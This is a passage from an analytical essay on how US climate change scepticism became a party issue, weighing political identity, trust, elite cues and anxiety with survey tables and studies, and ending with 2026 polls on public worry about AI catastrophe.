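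Experiments that change only the name attached to an argument have the same difficulty. Bayes and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus on oil drilling. Republicans thought an argument was weaker when they believed it came from Democrats, and Democrats showed the same bias against arguments from Republicans. This looks like loyalty, but readers who rely on a speaker's reputation to judge whether an argument's facts are accurate could respond the same way. The source should matter less, though, when they judge logic that is already on the page.

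The table experiments are harder to explain by distrust. Researchers gave everyone the same figures and asked what they showed, not whether participants believed them. Someone who distrusted the source could still work out whether 223 out of 298 is a bigger share than 107 out of 128. Some participants may have ignored the table and stated their own opinion, but Stagnaro and colleagues still found an effect of politics after taking earlier beliefs into account. Differences in trust therefore probably do not explain everything. But an effect of eight or nine points is much smaller than the party gap over climate change, so trust could still explain much of that gap.

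### Changing the motive

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change people's motives while keeping the evidence and its source the same. For example, Republicans could read the same scientific report and then state their beliefs either in private or in front of other Republicans. The audience should make them more sceptical if they are protecting their standing in the group, but should make no difference if they only distrust scientists. The researchers would also need to ask everyone again in private, to check whether the audience had changed what people believed or just what they were willing to say.

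A second experiment could vary trust instead. Participants might first learn how accurately the scientists had predicted something uncontroversial, such as crop yields. If Ben is reasoning honestly, a good record should also raise his likelihood ratio for a climate report from them. If he is protecting his identity, he will probably find another reason to dismiss the report.

Researchers have usually changed people's motives by encouraging them to be accurate. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment on an energy law, participants tended to support the law when their own party endorsed it and oppose it when the other party did. They also spent longer on the information when the other party endorsed the law, as if looking for faults. Explicitly asking them to form an accurate opinion weakened the influence of party. A 2020 experiment by Bayes, Druckman, Goods and Molden examined how different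 motives affect political reasoning. Bayes and colleagues cite it in their 2026 review as evidence that opinions about climate change depend on both the wish to fit in with a group and the wish to be right.

These results are evidence against the view that partisans already try their best to be accurate, because if they did, a reminder to be accurate should change nothing. But a request for accuracy also makes people pay more attention. Someone with no partisan motive might normally use a party endorsement as a shortcut and read the details only when asked to be accurate. Increasing the pressure to conform would be a cleaner test, because it gives people no reason to read more carefully. Bayes and colleagues call for more direct tests of which motives a situation arouses before anyone attributes the result to motivated reasoning.

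### When the weather turns dangerous

Kahan's argument about rationality assumes that people aren't harmed by their own mistaken beliefs. Someone whose house is likely to flood has a strong personal reason to be right about floods, so loyalty to a group should have less influence on what she believes. Bayes and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on whether extreme weather reduces that influence or, as terror management theory would predict, frightens people into defending their party's position more firmly.

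They found little support for either. Unusual temperatures do prompt people to look up climate change online, but in a study of 46 countries the increase was small and ended within days. After major hurricanes, discussion of climate change on Twitter rose by 80% in the affected regions, then quickly fell. Americans talk about climate change more after extreme weather, but the increase does not close the gap between Republican and Democratic areas.

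People also interpret the same weather differently. In one American study, liberals and conservatives reported similar harm from extreme weather, but liberals were more likely to say that climate change had made it worse. A hurricane in North Carolina moved Republicans in its path somewhat closer to Democrats on how threatening climate change is, but the most politically engaged and partisan Republicans became more sceptical.

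This persistence may not be a sign of bias, because a single storm, even one that damages a sceptic's home, is only weak evidence about what is causing climate change. Hurricanes happened before humans warmed the planet, so in the terms of the earlier calculation, the storm's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Bayes and colleagues found that, in ten American communities, people who reported more personal harm from a weather event were more supportive of policies to limit climate change. This was true of conservatives too. Distance from the event and the actual damage made no difference. People who already worry about the climate may be more inclined to see themselves as victims, so the finding doesn't show that feeling harmed by a storm persuades people.

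Decisions about immediate danger test the rationality argument better, because a mistake can be fatal. Bayes and colleagues cite a study that combined smartphone location data with election results in Florida. During a hurricane in 2017, residents of areas that leaned Republican were 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to heed advice to evacuate than residents of areas that leaned Democratic. It would be odd to call this individually rational, since few people would risk drowning to keep their neighbours' approval. Distrust of whoever issued the warning is an easier explanation, although people may also side with their group out of habit, even where it no longer serves them. The researchers found no such gap in earlier hurricanes, so the 2017 gap is unlikely to come from a lasting difference in how conservatives and liberals respond to danger.

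## How climate change became a party issue

The party gap over climate change, like the one over hurricane evacuations in Florida, has not always existed. In 1997, 48% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. At that time, you could tell almost nothing about someone's politics from whether they believed this.

Doubting climate change can show loyalty to a party only if people recognise doubt as that party's position. The identity account therefore has to explain how doubt came to be seen as the Republican position.

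### The gap since 1997

Gallup has asked the same questions for decades. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Effects have begun: Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) | Humans are the main cause: Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
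|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 | not asked | not asked | – |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 | 40% | 72% | 32 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 | 31% | 68% | 37 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 | 43% | 84% | 41 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 | 28% | 90% | 62 |

Democrats and Republicans moved apart on climate change between 2001 and 2008, but which party moved more depends on the survey question. Belief that the effects of climate change had begun rose by 15 points among Democrats and fell by 7 among Republicans, so most of the growth in that gap came from Democrats. Belief that humans were the cause hardly changed among Democrats but fell by 13 points among Republicans. A theory of Republican denial can therefore explain only part of the growing divide.

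Gallup interviews different people each year, so the gap may have widened partly because sceptical Democrats became Republicans and worried Republicans became Democrats. But switching parties does not change the national total, and the share of all Americans who thought the effects of climate change had begun fell from 61% in 2008 to 50% in 2010, so some people must have changed their minds. The share fell by 13 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats. The recession might explain the part of the fall that both parties shared, but it less readily explains the extra fall among Republicans.

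The growth of the gap since 2016 is also less clear than the table suggests. Republican acceptance of the human cause jumped from 35% to 43% in 2016, so starting from that year makes the later decline look steeper. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports Pew surveys in which Republican acceptance was 20% in 2016 and almost the same in 2026, while Democratic acceptance rose by nine points from 66%. Democrats therefore account for nearly all of the past decade's widening in Pew's surveys. Pew's figures are lower than the table's for both parties, probably because respondents can also say that they are unsure or that there is no solid evidence of warming.

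### Campaigns against the science

Politicians began to divide before most voters did. Swanson (2026), in *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, notes that President Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and set up the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1974, reporters at *Congressional Quarterly* observed that environmentalists in Congress came from both parties and included conservatives as well as liberals. Ronald Reagan's administration broke with this consensus in the 1980s by rolling back environmental rules, and by the 1990s members of Congress were clearly divided over climate change.

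Their votes changed in a similar way. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored members of Congress since 1970, with 100 for a perfect environmental record. Dunlap and colleagues show that Republicans once scored only modestly lower than Democrats, but by 2015 were voting almost unanimously against the group's position.

Dunlap and Aaron McCright attribute much of this change to organised climate denial, a campaign by fossil fuel companies, business associations, conservative foundations and think tanks to prevent regulation by casting doubt on climate science. Swanson writes that conservative campaigners at first opposed environmental rules and agencies directly, but struggled because the public still supported environmentalism in the 1980s, so they began attacking the science behind the rules. Their campaign went beyond solution aversion because they deliberately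 encouraged other people's doubts.

In a 2014 study, the sociologist Robert Brulle examined the tax records of 91 organisations that opposed action on climate change and found that their combined income was just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. On average, about $64 million a year of that came from foundations he could identify, most of them conservative. These sums are an upper limit on what the organisations spent on climate denial, because many of them also campaigned on other issues.

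The campaign intensified after Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008 and Democrats in Congress tried to pass legislation limiting emissions. Americans for Prosperity, a group linked to the industrialists Charles and David Koch, and other groups in the conservative Tea Party movement organised protests against the legislation. According to Dunlap and colleagues, doubt about human-caused climate change became normal among Republican politicians and activists, and conservative campaigners turned it into a "litmus test of cultural politics."

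Money spent on persuasion does not show that anyone was persuaded. To test whether denial messages work, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, had 1,591 Americans read made-up news articles about climate change. Half of the versions ended with 142 words summarising the usual claims of climate denial. Participants then rated their belief in climate change on a scale from 1 to 7, and their politics from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). The estimated effect of the denial passage on belief was

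effect = −0.68 + (0.10 × politics score).

This gives −0.58 points for an extreme conservative, −0.28 for a moderate, and almost exactly zero for an extreme liberal. So the passage persuaded people, but mainly those whose politics already made them receptive. Some articles also included about 300 words on why cutting emissions would benefit the economy, national security, public health or God's creation, but these arguments had little or no effect on belief in climate change. However, the volunteers were more liberal than the country as a whole, so many may already have been near the top of the scale, with more room to move down than up.

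Experimenters can make people read a denial message, but most people never read a think tank's report. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. Dunlap and McCright's argument does not depend on direct contact, because a campaign that persuades politicians and broadcasters can reach voters through them. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to blame the campaign or the politicians and broadcasters who spread its message.

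### Following one side or reacting against the other

Elite cues are signals from party leaders and the media that show people which position their side holds. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes them as shortcuts that save people the effort of judging a complicated subject. People who rely on these cues may pay little attention to whether they are accurate.

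Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tested how far such cues explain the rise and fall of American concern about climate change. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of public concern, then compared it with changes in the weather, scientific information, media coverage, statements by political leaders, and campaigning by advocacy groups. They report that extreme weather had no effect on overall concern and scientific information had very little.

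Statements by party leaders were the largest single influence on public concern about climate change. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012), a summary of the research, describes how concern rose after the 2006 release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary presented by the former Democratic vice president Al Gore. Concern fell when Republicans began questioning the threat in 2007. It rose briefly in 2009 as Democrats in the House of Representatives pushed for climate legislation, then dropped sharply when Republicans campaigned against a Senate bill.

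Nine years of quarterly figures provide 36 data points, which is not many for separating several influences that changed at once. Politicians also watch opinion polls, so some Republicans may have spoken up because they saw concern already weakening. The measure covers the whole public, so it cannot show whether the people who listened to Republican leaders were Republicans.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found instead that changes in climate scepticism were more closely associated with cues from Democratic leaders than with cues from Republican leaders. They used nearly 200 polls to measure scepticism, including scepticism among Republicans, and automated analysis of news coverage to measure what each party's leaders were saying. They argue that Republicans became more sceptical largely in reaction against Democrats. On this view, a Republican voter could have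 become sceptical just by seeing Gore on the news and concluding that climate change was a Democratic cause, without ever hearing a Republican politician dispute the science.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because politicians answer one another, often in the same news report. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, and they regard the results as further evidence that the cues cause scepticism. An experiment can show that people react to the other party's cues, but not how much of the change over two decades came from that reaction.

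Gallup's polls are only a rough check, but they show no sign of a strong immediate backlash against Gore among Republicans. Between March 2006, shortly before his film came out, and March 2007, the share of Republicans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 19% to 24%, and the share who thought the news exaggerated its seriousness rose from 52% to 56%. Each poll includes only a few hundred Republicans, so changes of this size could be chance. The larger shift came later, and by 2010 only 11% of Republicans worried a great deal and 72% thought the news exaggerated. By then Democrats were promoting climate legislation and Republicans were fighting it, so voters were getting cues from both parties.

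Whichever leaders mattered more, people who follow the news should have divided first, since they hear the most cues from leaders. This is roughly what happened. From 2001 to 2008, the gap between the parties over whether the effects of warming had begun was 30 points among college graduates and 15 among people without a degree. From 2009 to 2016, it was 45 points among graduates and 29 among everyone else, which is about as wide as the gap among graduates had been in the earlier period.

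Education is only a rough guide to who follows the news. Tesler (2017) examined news reception directly in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* and found that conservatives who took in more news were more sceptical about climate change, but no more or less likely to doubt evolution. Scientists agree on both subjects and many conservatives reject both conclusions, so a general dislike of science or unusual stubbornness would not explain why news mattered for only one of them. Tesler also found, in an experiment and in comparisons over time and between countries, that opinion about global warming changed with the amount of ideological rhetoric people encountered.

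People who honestly trust their own leaders would follow their cues much as people protecting an identity would, so none of this shows that identity is the motive. Either way, people should listen more readily to a messenger from their own side. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland gave 1,850 people an appeal about the dangers of climate change and varied its supposed source. Attributing the appeal to Republican or military leaders could make it more effective. This suggests that the leaders who helped create the party gap can still influence it, but it doesn't show why people listened to them.

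### Conservatives in other countries

If conservative psychology were enough to cause climate denial, conservatives should be more sceptical than their opponents in most countries. In spring 2016, psychologists tested this by surveying 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories. They asked about the causes of climate change and about four well-known conspiracy theories, such as those about the death of Princess Diana. They also measured political outlook in several ways, including two scales based on Kahan's work on cultural values.

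| Outlook | Correlation with climate scepticism in the United States | Average across all 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing (rather than left-wing) | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Conservative (rather than liberal) | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Favours hierarchy | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Favours individualism | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Believes conspiracy theories | 0.22 | −0.02 |

The United States had the highest correlation on every measure. Left–right position accounted for about 19% of the variance in scepticism there, compared with less than 1% at the average correlation of 0.09. Australia came second, with a left–right correlation of 0.30. The correlation was 0.08 in the United Kingdom and −0.04 in Germany. In India it was −0.20, so people on the right were slightly less sceptical than people on the left.

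About three quarters of the correlations were not statistically significant. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had only around 160 people per country, too few to detect a weak correlation reliably. So the results do not show that politics is irrelevant in Britain or Germany. The averages are more dependable, and for the four political measures they are small but above zero. That fits the left–right difference that Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found across 60 countries.

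These results are hard to explain if denial comes from conservative psychology alone. The needs that Jost sees behind system justification, for example, should be as common in Germany as in Ohio. Conservatives also presumably had much the same needs in 1997 as in 2010, so those needs cannot by themselves explain why the American gap over whether warming had begun grew from 4 points to 41 over those years. Cultural cognition has the same problem if it holds that hierarchical and individualist values lead to climate scepticism wherever people have them.

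Defenders of the psychological theories can reply that being on the right means different things in different countries. A British conservative, for example, may be more comfortable with regulation than an American one. The survey also measured scepticism with a single question about causes, so it could have missed doubts about how serious climate change is. The researchers found that the link between right-wing views and scepticism tended to be stronger in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. They suggest that industries there have more to lose and so more reason to campaign. But the finding also fits system justification theory, because climate science threatens the economic order more where the economy depends more on fossil fuels.

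The most plausible reading is that conservative beliefs make people receptive to climate denial, but that many conservatives adopt it only if someone promotes it. McCright and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since the denial passage changed conservatives' beliefs but not liberals'.

### When a risk becomes partisan

Some environmental threats never divided the parties this way. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, were helping to destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. As with climate change, the remedy was government regulation of industry. Yet the United States moved to ban CFCs in aerosols within two years, and governments agreed on an international treaty in 1987. Some chemical companies and politicians disputed the science, but leaders of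 both parties supported action, and no popular movement of ozone sceptics emerged.

So an unwelcome remedy and a hostile industry are not enough to make a risk partisan. The ozone case does not show which difference from climate change mattered most, because the parties' leaders agreed and manufacturers were also developing substitutes for CFCs, so regulation cost them much less than giving up fossil fuels would cost an oil company. Many conservatives doubt evolution without taking cues from political news, perhaps because they learn their position in church. A belief can therefore become a sign of group membership without help from politicians, but party leaders seem to have been important in making climate change a party issue.

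The climate and ozone cases suggest four conditions, which researchers could check for another risk, such as AI catastrophe:

1. **The remedy suits one party better than the other.** Researchers can describe the remedy to voters without saying who supports it, then compare the reactions of each party's supporters.
2. **A well-funded group with ties to one party would lose from the remedy.** The group should be paying for attacks on the evidence for the risk, as well as lobbying over the details of the law.
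3. **Party leaders publicly disagree about the risk itself.** Speeches, votes and news reports should show one party's leaders calling the danger serious and the other's calling it exaggerated. Disagreement over the remedy alone does not meet this condition.
4. **Ordinary voters know which position belongs to which party.** Most should be able to name each party's position when asked, and the gap in their own beliefs should be widest among people who follow political news.

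The evidence is better for the conditions about leaders and voters than for the one about a well-funded group, because nobody has compared enough risks to show that a party divide requires a campaign by such a group. If cues from party leaders create the divide, leaders should disagree before their voters do. If a gap as large as the one over climate change opened while the leaders of both parties still agreed, something else would have to be the cause.

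## Political identity and anxiety compared as predictors

Cues from party leaders help to explain why many Republicans doubt climate change, but fear might still have made those voters more receptive to them. Researchers can compare the two explanations by testing whether political identity or anxiety better predicts denial. Political identity is usually a much stronger predictor. But this comparison can understate the role of fear, because people who stop believing in a threat also stop worrying about it, whereas few people change party when they change their minds about the climate.

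### The 2016 meta-analysis

In *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016) combined 25 opinion polls and 171 academic studies covering 56 nations. They calculated the average correlation between belief in climate change and each of 27 variables. Of the academic studies, 131 measured belief in climate change in general and 40 measured belief in human causes specifically, so the results are mostly about literal denial.

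| Variable | Average correlation with belief | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a more left-wing party | 0.30 | 20 polls in the United States and Australia |
| Holding more left-wing views | 0.15 | US polls and a 32-country survey |
| Trusting scientists | 0.37 | 23 academic studies |
| Favouring free markets | −0.30 | 30 academic studies |
| Having experienced extreme weather | 0.05 | 9 academic studies |

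Squaring the correlations shows that party accounts for about 9% of the variance in belief and left–right views for about 2%. These shares are modest, but education (a correlation of 0.12), income (0.06) and sex (0.03) were weaker predictors than either.

Trust in scientists predicted belief slightly better than party did. Druckman and McGrath would expect this if people honestly disagree about which sources are credible. But people who reject climate change for some other reason may lose their trust in scientists as a result.

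The meta-analysis by Hornsey and colleagues examined 27 variables, none of which was fear. They deliberately left out how dangerous people think climate change is and whether people think anything can be done about it, because both judgements presuppose that climate change is real. This was a sensible way to avoid circular results, but in Witte's model those two judgements determine whether a frightened person tackles a danger or denies it. The meta-analysis therefore did not compare identity with anxiety, and its results do not show that identity matters more.

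### Party or ideology?

Hornsey and colleagues concluded that acceptance of climate change aligns more with support for particular parties than with underlying political ideology. This would favour the identity account.

However, the two averages cover different sets of countries. The party figure uses polls by Pew in the United States and Essential Research in Australia, while the ideology figure also includes a survey of 32 countries. In the 25-country survey of climate scepticism and conspiracy theories, the United States and Australia had the strongest links between left–right position and scepticism. Adding countries where politics and climate belief are barely related would lower the ideology average even if ideology and party mattered equally within each country. Hornsey and colleagues also analysed each variable separately and did not test whether the correlations differed.

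The variation between samples supports this explanation. Hornsey and colleagues' estimates imply that the true correlation of belief with ideology would lie between about −0.09 and 0.37 in 95% of samples, and the true correlation with party between about 0.18 and 0.41. Ideology may predict belief as well as party does in some places and not at all in others.

Azevedo and Jost found the reverse within one country, the United States, where conservatism predicted distrust of climate science better than party did. Their paper, *The ideological basis of antiscientific attitudes* (2021), also examined religiosity, authoritarianism, system justification and social dominance orientation, which is a preference for hierarchy between groups. Azevedo titled his summary of the research *The Primacy of Ideology in Explaining Antiscientific Attitudes*.

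Using a single country removes the problem of mismatched samples, but the result still depends on how well researchers measure each variable. Measurement error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. Suppose party and ideology both have a true correlation of 0.40 with denial, and the denial questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. Most people know which party they support, so the party question might have a reliability of 0.9. A single question about ideology might have a reliability of 0.5 if many people are unsure what "liberal" and "conservative" mean. The observed correlations would then be 0.34 for party and 0.25 for ideology.

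Measuring ideology with many good questions and party with one rough question could produce the opposite ranking. Azevedo and Jost measured several related outlooks, which may have made ideology look like a stronger predictor. Some of their other measures were limited. In PsyPost's *Conservative ideology is a robust and reliable predictor of antiscientific attitudes*, Azevedo acknowledges that the measure of trust in ordinary people over scientific experts had only two questions.

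How well ideology predicts denial also depends on which beliefs researchers count as ideology. Jylhä and Hellmer (2020) tested how climate denial relates to attitudes linked to right-wing populism, in samples of 1,587 and 909 people. The best predictor was a set of attitudes that included opposition to multiculturalism and feminism. Hostility to the establishment was only weakly related to denial, and the relation disappeared once they controlled for those attitudes.

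Opposing feminism doesn't give people a reason to fear a carbon tax, so solution aversion explains this result poorly. The identity account explains it better, since opposing feminism and doubting climate change may both be signs of belonging to the same political group. But a preference for traditional hierarchies is also a belief about how society should work, so a broad enough ideology account could include it.

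### Politics and anxiety in the same survey

To compare politics with anxiety, researchers have to measure both in the same people. *Psychological Self-Protection in the Face of Climate Change* (Wullenkord, 2021) reports a survey of 1,011 Germans recruited to match the population in age and gender. The survey measured six kinds of denial, political orientation from left to right, and climate anxiety.

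| Kind of denial | Correlation with right-wing orientation | Correlation with climate anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the facts (literal denial) | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| Doubting that the global effects will be severe | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| Doubting that the effects will be severe for oneself | 0.29 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Excusing one's own inaction | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| Denying any reason for guilt | 0.32 | −0.37 |
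| Avoiding the subject | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Right-wing orientation accounts for about 12% of the variance in literal denial, while climate anxiety accounts for less than 2%. More anxious people were also less likely to reject the facts, which is the opposite of what a simple fear account would predict.

More anxious people, however, were more likely to avoid the subject, and anxiety predicted avoidance about as well as political orientation did. So frightened people who believe in climate change but avoid news about it and calm people who dismiss the problem seem to be different groups with different motives. Avoidance was still related to ideology. It correlated at 0.27 with right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for obedience, strict laws and traditional norms), compared with 0.40 for literal denial.

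Wullenkord also tested self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel free, competent and close to others, and that they become defensive when these needs go unmet. The theory could explain why the same frightening news makes one person act and another look away. In her survey, people with unmet needs were somewhat more likely to avoid the subject (the correlation between satisfied needs and avoidance was −0.19), but hardly any more likely to reject the facts (−0.06). People with unmet needs were also slightly less likely to deny guilt, which the theory does not predict.

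The German results also complicate the case for system justification. In the American studies by Feygina and colleagues, people who thought their society was fair were more likely to deny environmental problems. In Germany, people who thought this were less likely to reject climate science (a correlation of −0.18). Wullenkord suggests that, in a country with high living standards and a social safety net, calling the system fair may be a reasonable judgement rather than a defence of privilege. If so, system justification predicts denial only where faith in the system is associated with the political right.

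The comparison favored political identity over anxiety because the anxiety questionnaire asked about serious symptoms, such as crying, or trouble sleeping and concentrating because of climate change. Few people reported them, and the average score was 1.81, where the lowest possible was 1. When most people score near the bottom of a scale, their scores cannot correlate strongly with much else. Someone who quietly dreaded the future would also have scored about the same as someone with no worries.

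Clara Kühner and colleagues found the same general pattern in a much larger body of research, pooling 94 studies of climate anxiety with 170,000 adults in 27 countries. *What is 'climate anxiety'?* (Dunne, 2025) reports that anxiety was more common among younger adults, women, people on the left and people who believe in climate change. A press release on the science news service idw (2025) adds that people who thought climate scientists agreed about the causes and dangers of climate change tended to be more anxious.

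Leite, Lopes and Pereira (2023), in *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair*, found much the same in Portugal. People on the left were more anxious than those in the centre or on the right, and more convinced that climate change is real and has serious consequences. These findings show who is anxious now, but not whether the calm people on the right were ever afraid.

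Fear also does not seem to push conservatives towards disbelief. In *How natural disasters and environmental fears shape American climate attitudes*, Garneau, Bedle and Stanfield (2024) analysed a 2023 survey on fear of natural and environmental disasters. More fearful people were more concerned about climate change, and fear of man-made disasters was associated with greater concern among conservatives in particular. Political differences over the risks and causes of climate change were smaller among the most fearful people.

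This is the opposite of Jacquet and colleagues' suggestion that even a little fear may make conservatives defensive. However, a conservative who accepted climate science years ago would also have learned to fear the disasters it predicts. The agreement among fearful people could therefore mean that fear persuades conservatives, or that conservatives become afraid after they accept the science.

### The problem of hidden fear

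Wullenkord uses Sally Weintrobe's psychoanalytic account, in which denial hides anxiety even from the person who feels it. On this account, someone whose denial succeeded would sincerely tell an interviewer that she isn't worried, just as someone who had never been worried would.

Suppose 100 people in each of two towns hear an alarming forecast about the climate. In Ashby, the forecast frightens 60 people. Half of them later decide it is false and calm down. In Brookfield, 30 people dismiss the forecast immediately because their party does, and it frightens 30 of the remaining 70. A researcher then surveys both towns.

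| | Ashby (fear causes denial) | Brookfield (loyalty causes denial) |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened at first | 60 | 30 |
| Anxious believers in the survey | 30 | 30 |
| Calm believers in the survey | 40 | 40 |
| Calm deniers in the survey | 30 | 30 |
| Correlation between anxiety in the survey and denial | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Correlation between fear at first and later denial | 0.53 | −0.43 |

The survey results are identical, although fear caused all the denial in Ashby and none of it in Brookfield. Only someone who had measured fear at the start could tell the towns apart. Wullenkord acknowledges that her data cannot show whether denial had numbed people's anxiety or whether they had never felt any.

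A strong correlation between party and denial doesn't rule out fear as a cause either. The 30 people in Ashby who stopped believing the forecast might all have been Republicans, because only Republicans had heard from politicians they trusted that it was wrong. Party would then predict denial very well, even though these people would have kept believing the forecast if it had not scared them.

Fear could be necessary for denial without predicting it. Fires need oxygen, but oxygen levels do not predict which houses burn down, because they are nearly the same everywhere. If climate news frightened almost everyone equally, differences in fear could not explain who became a denier, while differences in politics could. This possibility makes the fear account harder to refute, but less useful for explaining why one person denies climate change and her neighbour does not.

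### Looking for fear before the denial

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring people's general anxiety. It usually develops before someone has an opinion about the climate, and deciding that warming is a hoax would not cure it. If fear causes disbelief, generally anxious people should be more likely to disbelieve in warming, at least when they see no way to reduce the danger.

Leka and Furnham (2024), in *Correlates of climate change skepticism*, asked 502 European adults how far they agreed with 22 statements about climate change. They also measured political views and personality traits, including negative affectivity (a tendency towards anxiety, hostility and unstable moods). They used a statistical model to estimate how much each trait predicted denial when the others were held constant.

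The first kind of denial was rejection of climate science, which included doubting that humans are responsible for climate change and thinking that scientists distort their results. Being one standard deviation more liberal was associated with 0.35 standard deviations less rejection. The coefficient for negative affectivity was −0.06 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.19 to 0.07). This range is consistent with anxious people being very slightly more inclined to reject the science, but a large effect is unlikely.

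The second measure was close to doubt about impacts. One of its three statements was that climate change brings as many benefits as drawbacks. The coefficients were −0.37 for politics and −0.01 for negative affectivity. This measure was less reliable, because people who agreed with one statement often disagreed with the others.

Negative affectivity had almost no correlation with rejecting climate science (0.01) or doubting the impacts of climate change (0.07), even before adjustment for politics. The unadjusted correlations matter because adjusting for politics could hide the influence of fear if, as Jost argues, a need to manage threat makes people conservative.

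Other psychological traits added little predictive power. Age, sex, religiousness and politics together explained 16.3% of the variance in rejection of climate science, and adding self-esteem, tolerance of ambiguity, belief in a just world and five personality traits raised this only to 18.2%. Belief in a just world correlated with rejection at 0.17, but its coefficient fell to 0.02 once the model included politics and the other traits. This suggests that much of the correlation arises because conservatives are more likely both to believe in a just world and to reject the science. It does not refute Feinberg and Willer, whose theory concerns how people who believe in a just world react to dire messages.

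One result offers some support for the fear account. Negative affectivity correlated at 0.19 with belief in more outlandish ideas, such as that China invented global warming or that the threat is a ploy to promote nuclear power. This resembles the exaggerated ostrich effect that Haltinner and Sarathchandra proposed. But when Leka and Furnham controlled for the other traits, the coefficient fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). Few participants held these beliefs, and average agreement was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 9.

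General anxiety is only a rough substitute for fear of climate change. Hempel, Geiger and Betsch (2025), in *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety*, studied 1,003 people and found that climate anxiety was related to but distinct from neuroticism, a general tendency to negative emotion. A usually calm person may have been terrified by a documentary about melting ice, and a personality questionnaire would not detect that.

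Experiments give better evidence about causes because researchers decide at random who faces a threat. Neither the French videos nor the "doom and gloom" message in 63 countries raised average denial, and reminders of death have not reliably affected it. In Wullenkord's experiment with 392 German participants, threatening people's self-esteem did not increase denial either. She was testing the theory that people deny climate change partly to keep a good opinion of themselves. She measured denial with direct questions and with timed word-sorting tasks meant to reveal attitudes people do not report, so embarrassment about admitting to denial is unlikely to explain the result.

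A different set of experiments suggests that reminding people of warming makes them believe in it more. Researchers heated the laboratory or surrounded participants with dead trees, and Hornsey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 between such cues and belief in climate change across 15 studies. However, a hot room may not make people afraid, and other experiments with subtle reminders have often failed to replicate.

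Laboratory threats are mild, so natural disasters may be a better test. In *Experience, Narratives, and Climate Change Beliefs* (2024), Djourelova, Durante and colleagues matched the dates and locations of officially declared US disasters with large election surveys. After the same disaster, liberals became more concerned about climate change and the environment, while conservatives became less concerned. The gap between them widened by 11–17%, so a 40-point gap would grow to about 44 to 47 points.

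This is one of the few findings in which a real danger makes some people less concerned, as the fear account predicts. But liberals in the same places faced the same danger and became more concerned, so fear cannot explain the result unless politics also played a part. Djourelova and colleagues also found that liberal and conservative media gave conflicting accounts of climate change after disasters. News coverage may have made conservatives less concerned, whether or not the disaster had frightened them.

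Other research on disasters has found smaller changes. In National Observer (2024), a researcher named Howe says his review of studies of extreme weather found that disasters often made people who were already concerned more anxious, while dismissive people often stayed dismissive. The economist Constant Tra, whose team published a similar study that year, said that a disaster at best "kind of nudges people."

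National trends are even harder to interpret. Scientific American reports that the share of Americans who believe global warming is happening fell from 74% in 2023 to 68% in 2026, even as extreme weather became more costly. A drop in belief as danger rose would fit the fear account, but changes in what politicians were saying could also have caused it.

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could test Ashby's explanation against Brookfield's. Researchers would measure fear soon after people learned about the threat, then see whether the most frightened were more likely to become deniers than equally conservative people who had stayed calm. They would also need to check whether fear fell after people stopped believing in the threat. If denial relieves fear, the drop should be largest among those who were most afraid at first.

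Evidence of this kind is scarce. Kühner and colleagues included only correlational studies, and Wullenkord calls for long-term research because her surveys could not show what came first. She cites a ten-year panel study by Milfont and colleagues, which found that belief in climate change rose at similar rates among people of all ages. Younger people were more concerned, so if fear leads to denial, more of them might have stopped believing in climate change. The averages show no sign of this, although a few frightened people could have become deniers while most of their generation became more convinced.

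## Public doubt about AI catastrophe

Nobody appears to have run a panel study of that kind on AI, following people from their first alarm to see whether the most frightened became doubters. Most of what we know about public doubt comes from opinion polls, and the polls of 2026 show widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Until recently, people with no concern were about as common on the right as on the left.

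### Unease, regulation and survival

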